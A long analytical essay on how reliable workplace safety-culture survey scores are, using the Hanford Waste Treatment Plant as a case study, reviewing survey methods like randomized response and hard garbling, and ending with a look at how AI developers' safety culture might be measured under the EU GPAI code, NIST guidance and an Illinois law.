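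The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, investigated and published *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), which drew on 45 witnesses and more than 30,000 pages of documents. The board left others to judge whether Tamosaitis had faced retaliation, but it concluded that managers at both the Department and the contractor discouraged technical dissent, especially when it threatened the schedule or the budget. Several witnesses testified that raising such issues would hurt a person's career.

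One of the board's examples concerned how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air after a release. The Department's policy required the project to assume 1.0 centimetre per second, but in July 2009 a Bechtel study put the correct value for Hanford at 0.1 to 0.3. The lower figure means more danger to people offsite, because particles that settle slowly travel further. The former head of the Office of River Protection and the Department's chief of nuclear safety both testified that nobody had shared the study with them, although another witness said the Department knew of it by October 2010. Evidence like this gives Hanford a baseline that doesn't depend on survey answers.

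According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, contractor surveys, investigations and independent reviews had already found the same weaknesses repeatedly, but nobody had resolved them effectively. Supporters of targets would expect weaknesses to go unresolved where nobody's pay depends on the survey answers.

An earlier review by the Department's own health and safety office was more reassuring. It reported that some people feared retaliation or had lost confidence in management's support for safety, but that most staff on the project did not share these views. The board pointed out that managers had escorted staff to their interviews, which can make people less willing to express concerns. The board did not estimate how much the escorts changed the answers, and the assessors still heard about fear of retaliation. Even so, managers were already in a position to influence a culture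 assessment before the 2012 fee plan.

### What the 2012 fee plan paid for

After the board's finding, the Department revised its plan for Bechtel's award fee, a payment that depends on how officials rate the contractor's work. Under the plans that the Department of Energy (2012) sent to the board, Bechtel could earn up to $3.15 million for project management in each half of that year, and up to another $3.15 million for controlling cost and schedule. In 2010 and 2011 the Department had offered $2.0 million for project management and $4.3 million for cost. The revision moved $1.15 million per half-year from cost to project management, which is close to what critics of rewards recommend, that employers reduce competing incentives.

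Nuclear safety and quality culture counted for $787,500 per half-year, which was 25 per cent of the project management fee and an eighth of the whole award fee. Officials rated each item from 0 to 100 and paid that percentage of the money allotted to it, so each rating point for culture was worth $7,875.

To earn the money, Bechtel had to write and carry out a plan that dealt with the findings of the culture reports. It also had to develop metrics, run employee surveys, and arrange internal and external assessments. Officials would look at how well it corrected known problems, handled employees' concerns and dealt with differing professional opinions, which are formal technical disagreements with a management decision. They would also consider whether staff could raise concerns without retaliation. None of the criteria required a particular share of favourable survey answers, so Bechtel could,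 in principle, earn most of the fee with a very poor score if it ran the survey well and acted on the results.

A good score could still have helped Bechtel. Under the plan for the first half of 2012, the Department would use that period's culture metrics to assess performance in later periods. Bechtel was therefore developing measures that officials would later use to judge it, which gave it a reason to prefer flattering ones. The plan for the second half provided some protection, because officials would compare Bechtel's metrics with proven tools from elsewhere in the nuclear industry. Officials could also consider any relevant information, and a sharp rise or fall in the survey results would probably have influenced them.

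While the Department was still considering such changes, Ward Sproat, a Bechtel executive, argued that the company did not need them. In ExchangeMonitor's *Bechtel*, a trade press article, he said that a client shouldn't have to "incentivize people to do the right thing". He was more worried about heavy schedule incentives, which he thought would steer supervisors towards schedule and cost regardless of what "the guy at the top says". Bechtel was under criticism, so Sproat had an interest in saying that it would improve without being paid to. But his point about supervisors agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and Bechtel's contract did contain separate payments for meeting milestones.

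Officials announced their first decision under the new plan that September. The Office of River Protection (2012) told Bechtel that it had taken "positive steps" on nuclear safety and quality culture, but that its performance in engineering, quality management, contract management and procurement had declined significantly. Bechtel may have moved effort from engineering to culture because culture now earned it part of its fee. It is hard to be confident about this, because engineering still carried 20 per cent of the project management fee and the decision covered only six months.

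### Surveys after the fee plan

The Department assessed the project's culture in late 2011, early 2014 and early 2015. Each time, assessors from outside the Office of River Protection combined a staff survey with interviews, focus groups, observation and rating scales that turn what interviewees say into numbers. They used the same methodology so they could compare results.

If the fee had led people to inflate their answers, the 2014 results should have been better than those of 2011. *ORP Employees Concerned Over New Mgmt. Approach for Bechtel at WTP* (Fletcher and Nartker, 2014) reports that the assessors found a "lack of significant measurable change in employee perceptions" at both the federal office and the contractor. Bechtel had introduced many new initiatives by then, and its employees were confused about which ones mattered. The fee plan may have encouraged Bechtel to introduce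 so many, because it gave credit for plans, metrics and programmes.

The flat results are only modest evidence against gaming, because Bechtel did not run the survey, could not choose who answered it, and earned nothing directly from a high score. The assessors invited a random 30 per cent of its staff, and about 64 per cent of those invited replied. The results do suggest that paying for even a fairly large culture programme doesn't automatically produce better answers.

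Some interviewees described people managing other information. At Bechtel, they spoke of "a lot of subterfuge" to keep problems below the reporting threshold, and many worried that reporting a mistake would affect their performance ratings. At the Office of River Protection, many complained that managers were increasingly downgrading or removing assessment findings when they shouldn't. If they were right, this illustrates Goodhart's point that authorities who want to show success may not look hard at the result. The assessors recorded these claims as perceptions, and the office's head, Kevin Smith, gave a much more positive account. He told the same publication that Bechtel's staff now competed with federal inspectors to report a problem first, "because they want the credit". Both accounts could be true if people hurried to report problems when they expected credit but kept quiet when they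 expected blame.

According to Fletcher and Nartker, the federal office awarded Bechtel about 48 per cent of the available fee for the second half of 2013, the company's lowest award up to then.

The 2014 survey also shows how a low score can become a political problem even when no bonus depends on it. Only 30 per cent of respondents at the federal office felt they could openly challenge management's decisions. Senator Ron Wyden took this to mean that 70 per cent felt unable to speak freely about safety problems. But challenging a manager's decision is different from reporting a hazard, and his 70 per cent would also include anyone who gave a neutral answer. After a senator has used its survey this way, an office has a reason to want a better result next time.

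The survey in the Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2015) measured twelve norms of behaviour, such as how far people avoid decisions for fear of blame. Bechtel's scores improved on all twelve, and ten of the changes were statistically significant. The federal office's scores also moved in the right direction on all twelve, but none of the changes was significant.

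The same people answered all the questions, so a general lift in mood could raise all twelve norms at once. A new manager whom people liked might be enough to cause this. Twelve improvements out of twelve may therefore look like stronger evidence than they are, even when no single change is significant. The chance of all twelve rising would be 1 in 4,096 if each norm were equally likely to rise or fall and moved independently of the others.

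The assessors had good reasons to think that at least part of Bechtel's improvement was real. Staff at all levels were more positive in interviews than in 2011 or 2014. They cited clearer responsibilities, a reorganisation of engineering and nuclear safety, and new senior leaders whom they saw often. But the Department of Energy also reported that some construction workers still thought raising concerns affected decisions about layoffs and promotions, and that some staff expected to be blamed if they sought medical help for a minor injury. People who believe this have a reason to be guarded when they answer a questionnaire too. The assessment team had also changed. An outside company supported data collection and analysis in the first two assessments, but in 2015 the Department's own staff did most of this work and used a survey company mainly to administer the questionnaire.

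Comparing Bechtel with the federal office is a weak test of whether money at stake affects scores, although only Bechtel could earn an award fee. Bechtel improved more between 2014 and 2015, but it presumably had more respondents, which makes it easier for a change of a given size to reach significance. The two organisations also had different leaders and different problems. Bechtel's survey results had barely changed in the first two years after the Department introduced the fee, which makes it harder to credit or blame the fee for the improvement. Later figures from the federal office weaken the comparison further.

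### Why the board closed its recommendation

In July 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board closed its 2011 recommendation after deciding that the Department had dealt with the causes of the Board's concerns. The Board's staff had visited Hanford in July 2018 and set out their evidence in *Effectiveness of Actions to Improve WTP Safety Culture* (2019).

The evidence included a survey of federal employees. The Office of River Protection matched some of the survey's questions to elements of safety culture and found that favourable answers to them rose by 22.4 percentage points between 2013 and 2017. The office's managers took this as proof that their corrective actions had worked, and the board's staff agreed.

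A rise of that size is impressive, but the office chose which questions to count. Its favourable answers also rose by 16.2 points on indices that the government's personnel agency defines, such as employee engagement, and that rise is harder to dismiss because the office didn't choose the questions. The 6.2-point difference between the two rises may reflect the office's particular attention to safety culture, or it may come from the choice of questions. An office that picks questions after seeing several years of answers can easily end up with a favourable set, even if it picks them in good faith.

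This improvement happened without an award fee, so scores can evidently rise without one by more than Bechtel's owner or client might hope to buy. But the office was under a formal recommendation from the board, and its survey results were evidence in the decision to lift it. Even without a bonus, then, its managers had a motive to influence the answers, though no one has suggested that they did.

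Other indicators from the same report were less encouraging. Condition reports, in the table, are entries in Bechtel's database of problems that need correcting.

| Indicator | Change | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal staff who could disclose a suspected violation without fear of reprisal | Down 5.3 points, 2016–17 | A dip after several good years | Fear was returning |
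| Bechtel's condition reports | Fewer every year since 2015, without a matching drop in activity | Fewer problems | Less willingness to report them |
| Anonymous condition reports at Bechtel | Seven in the latest year, four in the previous two years combined | Chance | More fear of giving a name |
| Differing professional opinions at Bechtel | Eight in 2011–15, none in 2016–17, three in 2018 | Staff settled disagreements informally | Staff gave up on the process for a time |

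There were only eleven anonymous reports, and even if the rate had not changed, seven or more of them would fall in the latest year about 4 per cent of the time. Somebody who looks through enough indicators will usually find a result that unusual by chance. The steady fall in condition reports is more troubling because it lasted for several years. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff could not tell what had caused it and advised Bechtel to find out. Survey scores could rise and reports could fall because a site had become safer, or because its staff had become more cautious about speaking up.

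The best evidence of real improvement came from how people worked. In 2014 independent experts found 519 weaknesses in the design of the plant's facility for low-activity waste. Bechtel's first dealings with the experts were somewhat adversarial. In 2017 Bechtel and the federal office had to prepare a safety analysis for the same facility against a tight deadline. They put staff from both organisations in a "war room", recorded disagreements in the minutes and passed them promptly to managers, who met weekly to settle them. Federal staff who helped draft a section took no part in approving it.

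The board's staff also sat in on a similar meeting about quality assurance and saw constructive discussion. They were struck that the federal office gave them raw minutes and other unpolished material. People can stage a friendly meeting for a visiting inspector, particularly one who may recommend closing an investigation, but months of minutes are harder to stage. The war room, though, shows most clearly that the contractor and its supervisor were getting on better. In 2014 some federal staff had worried that a more collaborative relationship was making the office less independent. Agreement between the two sets of managers may not make it easier for an engineer to voice an unwelcome opinion.

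The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff thought the work was unfinished, and criticised the surveys in particular. About 65 per cent of Bechtel's staff usually responded. An outside organisation, Oak Ridge Associated Universities, had originally developed the questionnaire, but Bechtel took over when this became too expensive. Bechtel then changed the questions from one survey to the next, which made trends harder to follow. The board's staff recommended consistent questions and more frequent assessments by outsiders.

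They also warned about pressure from the Department's headquarters to keep to the schedule. A revised contract had also put more weight on completing specific pieces of work and less on officials' yearly judgement of Bechtel's performance, according to the Weapons Complex Monitor, a trade publication. The 2017 scorecard was the first under the new terms. Officials judged safety culture as part of that yearly evaluation, so the change probably reduced the financial importance of culture relative to construction progress.

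Officials' later ratings are a poor measure of culture by itself. ExchangeMonitor reports that Bechtel earned $5 million of a possible $7.87 million for 2019, with a single rating of "very good" covering environment, safety, health and quality assurance. A strong record on waste permits or injuries could make up for a mediocre one on dissent.

### The 2023 review of Hanford's surveys

Bechtel and a partner company surveyed the whole project in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023) examined how the companies wrote the questions, collected the answers and used the results. The reviewers read 143 documents and interviewed the people responsible.

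The reviewers thought well of the programme overall. They called it well documented and structured, and judged that managers used the results to make decisions. They listed five best practices, three at the contractor and two at the federal office. One was a panel from across the project that compared survey results with other information about culture. The reviewers did not find or allege any gaming.

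Another of the best practices addressed nonresponse. Many construction workers have no ready access to a computer, so the contractor gathered them in groups during working hours, showed each question on a screen and read it aloud. Workers answered with handheld clickers that could not identify them, and the people running the sessions explained that taking part was voluntary. Some workers may still find it uncomfortable to answer in a room with their colleagues.

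The questions were a weak point because Bechtel had started with items that specialists had tested, then significantly reworded several without testing the new versions. The Department of Energy did not report whether the changes made favourable answers more or less likely, and Bechtel would not know without testing the old and new wording side by side. Four years earlier, the board's staff had complained about changing questions.

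The external assessments had a similar problem. Interviewers asked whether leaders were often in working areas "observing, coaching, reinforcing standards" and promptly correcting deviations. A worker whose supervisor is always present but never corrects anything has no good answer. The team was also not fully external, because half of its members came from other organisations at Hanford or elsewhere in the Department, and each worked with a representative of the contractor. If these pairs interviewed staff together, staff were describing their employer in front of a colleague who represented it. The reviewers did not criticise this arrangement, although it raises a milder version of the board's objection to escorts.

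The response rate for the 2021 survey was 58 per cent, the lowest of the three. The reviewers considered this adequate because it was above 50 per cent, a common rule of thumb. But a score can be far off even when the response rate passes that threshold. If 80 per cent of respondents at a site with a 58 per cent response rate were favourable, the true figure could be anywhere from 46 per cent, if all the non-respondents were unfavourable, to 88 per cent, if they were all favourable. Neither extreme is likely, but the response rate alone cannot rule out any figure in between.

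More seriously, the contractor did not report response rates for individual groups, and the Department of Energy noted that some could have been below 50 per cent. Suppose a quarter of a site's staff work in construction, where 40 per cent respond and half of those responses are favourable. Among the other staff, 64 per cent respond and 85 per cent of those responses are favourable. The site's overall response rate is 58 per cent and its score is 79 per cent. If the respondents in each group are typical of it, the true score is 76 per cent, only three points lower. But a manager who looks only at the total would not know that half the construction staff are unhappy.

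The reviewers mentioned cases within the Department where well-structured assessments had missed serious problems in an important group because most people elsewhere were positive. They did not name the sites, so readers cannot weigh the cases, but the Department had no obvious reason to invent failures of its own methods.

Staff also wrote 226 comments with the 2021 survey, but the contractor's report did not discuss how they related to the scores. That seems a waste, because a comment about missing permits is far more useful to a manager than an average score of 3.7. The reviewers traced much of the trouble to the fact that the people who ran the survey had experience in safety but no training in survey methods.

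An honest company could easily make every one of these mistakes, so they don't make the Hanford scores fraudulent. Bechtel took over the questionnaire to save money, but culture still affected its fee. Officials cited both strengths and weaknesses in nuclear safety and quality culture for the 2020 award, and only strengths for 2021. When a contractor writes its own questions, runs its own survey and is paid partly on its client's opinion of its culture, outsiders may be unable to interpret its score even if it has done nothing dishonest.

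### How strong the evidence is

Hanford provides good evidence that culture measurements can become unreliable without deliberate gaming. Two federal bodies documented the escorts, the altered questions and the missing response rates, and those findings hold whatever the motives were. There is weaker evidence that these problems inflated scores, because untested questions and nonresponse can lower scores as well as raise them.

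Hanford provides little evidence that the award fee itself led people to manage the scores. Early results stayed flat after the fee was introduced, and the federal office's scores later rose substantially without one. This is only weak evidence against critics of climate bonuses, because the Department paid for having a programme and running it well, which is much closer to what those critics propose than to a bonus for reaching 75 per cent favourable. Hanford therefore shows more about how hard scores are to interpret than about how people respond to such a bonus.

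Much of the case that tying pay to climate scores leads to gaming rests on analogy with the coached test scores in Texarkana and the fudged injury figures in Hopkins and Maslen's companies. These examples make it likely that some managers would try to influence a climate score that decided their pay, but they are a poorer guide to how often the managers would succeed. Pupils are happy to give the answers a teacher has drilled, whereas workers may resent coaching and mark their supervisor down for it. Workers at a contractor that could lose its contract might cooperate, because they share the stake. The analogy therefore probably holds better for contracts that a whole workforce depends on than for one manager's bonus.

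To test directly whether bonuses lead to managed scores, a company could survey all its sites in the same way and pay managers at a randomly chosen half for higher scores. Auditors who did not know which sites had the bonus would check permits, overdue repairs and staffing before and after it was introduced. If scores and audit results both improved more at the bonus sites, the managers probably raised their scores by making the sites safer. If only the scores improved more, the bonus had produced managed scores, whether through coaching or through sincere but ineffective campaigns.

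The number of sites needed is reasonable. If its sites varied as much as those of the chemical manufacturer that Bergman and colleagues studied, the company would need about 32 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 points, enough to lift an average site into the top quarter. It would need only about 16 in each if it adjusted for the previous year's scores and these had a correlation of 0.7 with the new ones. The manufacturer had 42 sites in that survey, enough for two groups of 16 but not two of 32. The audits would cost far more than the questionnaires, and detecting a change in audit results might take more sites, depending on how much those results vary.

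## How to tell an earned score from a managed one

Few companies will pay bonuses to a random half of their managers to test the effect on scores, so an auditor normally has only one site, a score that went up, and a manager who says the place is safer. Supporters of targets think careful design can make such a score safe to rely on, or even to reward, while critics think managers will find a way around any design. The available methods deal fairly well with missing answers, and some help when staff are afraid to answer honestly, but they do much less when staff want the score to be high.

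### Who answered

Suppose an invented site of 200 people gets 150 answers two years running, and its score rises from 66 to 90 per cent favourable.

| Group | Favourable, year 1 | Possible range | Favourable, year 2 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift (90 people) | 58 of 72 (81%) | 64–84% | 71 of 81 (88%) | 79–89% |
| Night shift (50) | 16 of 36 (44%) | 32–60% | 11 of 15 (73%) | 22–92% |
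| Contractors' crews (60) | 25 of 42 (60%) | 42–72% | 53 of 54 (98%) | 88–98% |
| Whole site (200) | 99 of 150 (66%) | 50–75% | 135 of 150 (90%) | 68–93% |

In its review of the Hanford surveys, the Department of Energy quotes a rule of thumb that a response rate of 70 per cent is "very good". This site's rate was 75 per cent in both years. But the night shift's rate fell from 72 to 30 per cent, and more responses from day workers and contractors made up the difference.

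The low end of each range assumes that all the missing people were unfavourable, and the high end assumes that they were all favourable. If a share r of the staff respond, and a share s of those are favourable, the true favourable share of all staff lies between rs and rs + (1 − r). For the night shift in year 2, r is 0.30 and s is 0.73, so the range runs from 0.22 to 0.92.

The night shift's apparent rise from 44 to 73 per cent therefore means almost nothing. The two ranges for the whole site overlap, so opinion could just possibly have got worse. The contractors' ranges don't overlap, so missing answers can't explain their rise. Either the crews think better of the site, or different people now work in them, or the same people have changed what they are prepared to say.

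An auditor can narrow a range by following up some of the people who did not answer. If she picks ten of the night shift's 35 non-respondents at random and three of them are favourable, her best estimate for the whole shift is 43 per cent, about the same as the year before. A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate, and some people may refuse again. She should also take the number of staff from the payroll and the contractors' gate records, because the invitation list leaves out anyone the manager chose not to invite.

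### How people answered

Fifty-three favourable answers out of 54 is suspicious, so the auditor's next step is to look at each question separately. A real improvement usually raises scores on some questions more than others. If the company hired fitters, the score for having enough people should rise more than the score for training. If the contractors' scores ranged from 41 to 83 per cent favourable across the questions in year 1, and from 96 to 100 per cent in year 2, somebody may have told them what to say.

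A sudden loss of variation is weak evidence by itself, though, because answers bunch together as a score approaches 100 per cent, whatever the cause. If each worker's view is either favourable or not, the standard deviation falls from 0.49 at a score of 60 per cent to 0.14 at 98 per cent. A fair comparison is with sites that score about as high and that the auditor has good reason to trust. A general lift in mood can also raise all the scores at once, as it may have at Hanford.

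Reversed items give a better test. Somebody who agrees both that supervisors stop unsafe work and that people skip steps when the schedule is tight may be ticking "agree" for every item. If the number of such forms jumps from three to 25 between surveys, the auditor has reason to ask why. But tired or careless people also fill in forms this way, and a supervisor who knows the questionnaire can tell the crew which items to disagree with.

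### Checking the score against other evidence

Triangulation means checking evidence from one method against evidence from others. According to the Department of Energy, most authorities on assessing organisations recommend collecting both numbers and people's accounts. The department criticised Hanford's contractor for not recording how it combined the two, since without that record an outsider can't tell whether the interviews changed anybody's mind about the score.

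Interviews are most useful when the auditor asks about events. If she asks "When did somebody last stop a job, and what happened to them?", she can look up the date in the permit log, whereas people are likely to repeat the official answer if she asks "Is safety a priority here?" If almost all the contractors agree that supervisors stop unsafe work, but none of ten chosen at random can remember a stoppage and the log records none, she should doubt the score. Perhaps no job needed stopping, so she would also want to look at the jobs themselves.

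Concerns that staff raise inside the company are harder to interpret, as the fall in Bechtel's condition reports showed. Complaints to a regulator or another outside body can help, because the site manager has much less control over them. If the climate score rises while internal concerns fall and outside complaints increase, staff may have stopped trusting the internal route. If concerns and complaints both fall and inspections find fewer faults, the score looks more credible.

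Outside complaints are hard to interpret because they are rare. A rise from two one year to five the next could be chance. If each of the seven complaints were equally likely to fall in either year, five or more would land in the second year 23 per cent of the time. The count also depends on things other than safety, such as whether a regulator has just advertised a hotline. One detailed complaint about a bypassed alarm is more useful evidence than the total.

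Several checks are better than one only if their errors are independent. Suppose an earned score passes a given check 80 per cent of the time and a managed score passes it 40 per cent of the time. An auditor who initially thinks the two equally likely should be 67 per cent confident that the score is earned after one pass, and 89 per cent after three independent passes. But if the manager chose the interviewees, briefed the crew for the survey and decides which concerns go into the database, three passes may justify little more confidence than one.

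If the score rose while repairs, staffing and permits stayed the same, an auditor can call it managed, but she usually can't tell whether anyone cheated.

### Survey methods that protect the respondent

Checks made after a survey can't recover what frightened workers would have said if they had felt safe, so survey researchers have tried to make honest answers less risky. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review of 121 experiments on reducing socially desirable answers, found 13 types of method. The best known began with Stanley Warner's 1965 paper *Randomized Response*.

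Each worker spins a spinner out of others' sight. With probability p it points to a sensitive statement, such as "I have started a job without a permit this year". Otherwise it points to the opposite, "I have not started a job without a permit this year". The worker answers only "yes" or "no" to say whether that statement is true of them, so nobody else knows which statement they answered.

The yes answers come from two sets of people. If the true share who have started without a permit is π, a share πp have done it and got the sensitive statement, and a share (1 − π)(1 − p) have not done it and got the opposite. The total share of yes answers, L, is therefore

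L = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

which rearranges to

π = (L − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.75 and 40 per cent saying yes, π is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50, or 30 per cent.

The protection is only partial, because a hostile manager who saw a worker's answer would still learn something. In this example, a worker who says yes has a 56 per cent chance of having started without a permit, compared with 30 per cent for the staff in general. Moving p closer to 0.5 protects workers better, but at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information.

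Protecting respondents this way also makes the estimate less precise. With n respondents the standard error is √(L(1 − L)/n) / (2p − 1), which is about 0.049 for 400 people. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a standard error of 0.023, and the spinner would need about 1,830 people to match it. With 400 people, the two methods are about equally accurate if 15 per cent of the workers with something to admit deny it when asked directly, and the spinner is more accurate if more of them do. This assumes that everybody follows the spinner. A company could use the method across several sites, but it would be of little use for a single crew. Even if all 20 members of a crew took part, the spinner's randomness alone would produce a standard error of 19 percentage points.

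Warner expected people to cooperate more when each answer revealed less about them, but he thought experiments should test this. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, ran a demanding online experiment with 6,152 people. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and won two dollars if they reported being right. Only one in six would be right by chance, so the researchers could work out that about a quarter of players had cheated. When asked directly, only 10 per cent of the cheats admitted it.

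Three later variants of randomised response did no better overall. The most promising was the crosswise model, in which people say whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. It identified nearly 30 per cent of the cheats, but it also wrongly counted about 11 per cent of the honest players as cheats. A company that used it at a site where every worker had a permit might conclude that one in nine did not. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) investigated whether people had misunderstood the instructions. Höglinger and Jann did not test Warner's original design, and their participants were anonymous internet users, who have less to fear than an electrician whose supervisor knows her handwriting.

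A list experiment is easier to explain. Half the staff, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same three plus the sensitive one, that they have started a job without a permit. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.8, about 30 per cent of staff have done so. This estimate is even less precise, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points for 400 people if each harmless statement is true of half the staff, independently of the others.

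A company could compare the list result with a direct question to see how much people hide, but the comparison can mislead. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) points out that biases in opposite directions can cancel out and appear to be absent. That could easily happen in a climate survey if contractors flatter the site to keep their contract while permanent staff exaggerate their complaints to win a pay claim.

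*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023), a study at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, describes both methods as badly suited to repeated use at work. It argues that a worried worker can ignore the spinner and give the safe answer, and that managers can tell staff always to report the smallest plausible number on a list. Once enough people do this, an incriminating answer stands out again and the protection disappears.

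In their alternative, which they call hard garbling, the survey system does the randomising instead of the worker. It records a random portion of the answers as complaints, whatever people said, so anybody with a complaint on file can say that the system put it there. If the system does this to 20 per cent of answers and 36 per cent end up as complaints, the share of workers who actually complained is (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 20 per cent.

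Boudreau and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants by phone. Asked directly about their supervisors, 9.9 per cent reported threatening behaviour, 1.5 per cent physical harassment and 1.8 per cent sexual harassment. Hard garbling, which gives workers a way to deny their answers, raised these figures by 45, 290 and 271 per cent respectively. Leaving out the names of the worker's team and supervisor had no significant effect, nor did a friendly chat beforehand. These workers seem to have needed deniability, so a company's promise of anonymity may not be enough.

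The study had no record of actual harassment to compare with the reports, and a higher reporting rate is not always more accurate, as the dice games showed. Hard garbling is at least simple for workers, who only have to answer the question. But they must believe that the surveyor alters the records, so a reputable outsider probably has to run the survey. The company also can't discipline a supervisor over a single complaint, because a computer may have invented it.

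None of these methods helps when a contractor's crew needs a good score to keep its contract, because the crew has a reason to answer favourably even when its answers are completely private.

### What the company pays for

A company that wants to keep a reward can change how it runs the survey or what it pays for.

| Design | What it makes harder | Gaming that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body runs the survey | Choosing who gets an invitation, reading people's answers | Coaching; a surveyor who wants the contract renewed | Fees |
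| Fixed wording | Softening the questions | Working only on the known items | Poor questions stay in use |
| Unannounced items | Rehearsing particular answers | Asking the crew to be positive about everything | New items have no history; staff may distrust secrecy |
| Missing answers count as unfavourable | Keeping critics away | Pressing people to respond, then coaching them | Sites lose out when people decline for harmless reasons |
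| Paying for participation | Gains from favourable answers | Pestering; forms that people fill in carelessly | Money spent on forms rather than repairs |
| Paying for completed repairs | Claiming improvement without doing any work | Choosing easy repairs, leaving hard ones off the list | Regular audits |
| No reward | Earning money from a flattering score | Wanting to impress the boss | Managers may ignore the survey |

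A company can use both fixed wording and unannounced items. It could ask the same 20 questions every year and add ten from a larger bank, having tested the whole bank on random samples of staff the year before for a baseline. If scores rise by 15 points on the familiar questions and three on the new ones, the manager has probably been targeting the familiar questions. A real improvement at the site should raise scores on both sets, as long as they cover the same subjects.

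Counting missing answers as unfavourable would put the invented site at 68 per cent in year 2 instead of 90, and the manager could no longer gain from the night shift not responding. But she would have a strong reason to press them to respond, and the survey would in practice stop being voluntary. Staff might also think the rule unfair. *Safety Rewards*, a case study by Oswald, Sherratt and Smith, concludes that safety reward schemes do good only when people in the organisation consider the decisions behind them fair.

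*Positive reinforcement*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, gives an anecdote about a company that skipped these precautions. Against advice, it paid bonuses on the scores from daily safety observations and treated production separately from warehouse and shipping. Production scored higher and got more money. Scores became inflated, people made fewer observations, and rebuilding trust took several months. If the observers shared in the bonus, as seems likely, they were much like workers filling in a climate survey that decides their own pay. The article doesn't name the company or give figures.

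An auditor can verify completed repairs, but a company that pays managers for completing them would have to weight each repair by risk. Otherwise, a manager could be paid for replacing 40 light bulbs while leaving a worn valve in place. Someone other than the manager should also decide which repairs count. With both safeguards, this looks like the best of the pay-linked designs for physical hazards. It does little for workers who are afraid to stop a job, because physical repairs don't address that fear.

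Some companies have started removing safety measures from bonuses. One is the energy company whose staff mostly thought their bonus made no tangible difference to safety. *Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) explains how it reached that decision. A research team first interviewed senior leaders from 27 companies in hazardous industries. Leaders from 26 of the companies described harmful effects of rewarding safety results, mainly that people reported fewer incidents. About 85 per cent of the oil and gas companies in the sample linked bonuses to such results, compared with roughly 20 per cent in aviation and nuclear power.

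The team then held semi-structured interviews with 48 of the energy company's employees, from every level and region, and sorted the transcripts by theme. Part of the annual bonus depended on recordable injuries and releases of hazardous material. Many interviewees thought this could lead people to not report incidents or to classify them as less serious, and that arguments over classification took time away from safety. But quite a few wanted to keep safety in the bonus because it showed that safety mattered alongside profit and production. Some saw merit in rewarding safety activities at their own site instead.

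The company took the injury measure out of the bonus as a step towards ending the practice, but kept the measure for hazardous releases for the time being. It continued to give small immediate awards, from a thank-you to shopping vouchers, for conduct in line with its values, including safety. As Chadwick-Jones argues, this shows that reform is possible, but the article has no figures on whether reporting became more honest afterwards.

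A company's own records might show whether injuries were going unreported. If reports of minor injuries rise after the company stops paying bonuses for low injury counts, while serious injuries, which are harder to hide, stay level, people had probably not been reporting the minor ones. The same approach would work for a climate score. If a company stops paying bonuses for the score and it drops from 90 to 70 per cent the next year, with the same questions, similar response rates in every group and no change in repairs or staffing, the earlier 90 was probably managed.

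## Culture metrics as governance signals at AI developers

Boards, auditors and regulators have to decide how far to trust an AI developer's own account of its safety. A safety climate score could serve as a governance signal, meaning evidence for that decision. Early warning is especially valuable with AI developers because the harms that worry people most include a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

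So far, rules for AI developers call for little measurement of safety culture. A European code mentions staff surveys as one example of good practice, while a new Illinois law and a White House accord concentrate on technical and managerial controls. The nearest practice is a survey in which the AI developer Anthropic asked its staff what a model could do, rather than how seriously the company took safety.

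### What the rules and pledges cover

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to asking for a climate survey. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

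Signatories promise in Measure 8.3 of that chapter to "promote a healthy risk culture". One of the measure's seven example indicators is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models. The surveys should also find that staff know where to raise concerns and understand the company's framework, the document that sets out how it manages these risks. Other indicators include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and internal reporting channels that people use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the measure with regular reminders about the whistleblower policy and opportunities for staff to challenge decisions.

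The words "and/or" join the seven examples, so a company can apparently meet its commitment without surveying anyone. The measure sets no passing score and does not require the company to publish the results. The code is far more specific about responsibilities. For instance, for officials to presume that a company has met the measure on responsibilities, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development.

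The wording of the European code's survey indicator is a weakness because it treats a favourable finding as a sign of a healthy culture, so a company that wants to satisfy officials benefits from a good score. Medicare, by contrast, gives hospitals credit for running a survey and acting on it. The incentive is small while the survey is only one of seven examples in the code, but it would grow if the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, came to expect a numerical score.

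Turning the indicator into a single number would also mean combining three different questions. Suppose 95 per cent of staff know the reporting channels, 90 per cent understand the framework and 55 per cent are comfortable raising concerns. The average is 80 per cent, which looks healthy even though nearly half the staff may be reluctant to speak. A training course can improve the first two figures, but the third depends on what happened to people who raised objections before.

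American guidance is vaguer. The voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, includes an item calling for policies and practices that foster a "safety-first mindset" (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1*). An auditor can easily confirm that such a policy exists, but finding out whether engineers have the mindset is difficult, and the item prescribes no score for it.

Under a law Illinois passed in July 2026, large AI developers must hire an independent third party every year, from 2028 at the earliest, to audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls, according to a law firm's summary, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, which predates the signed law, defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

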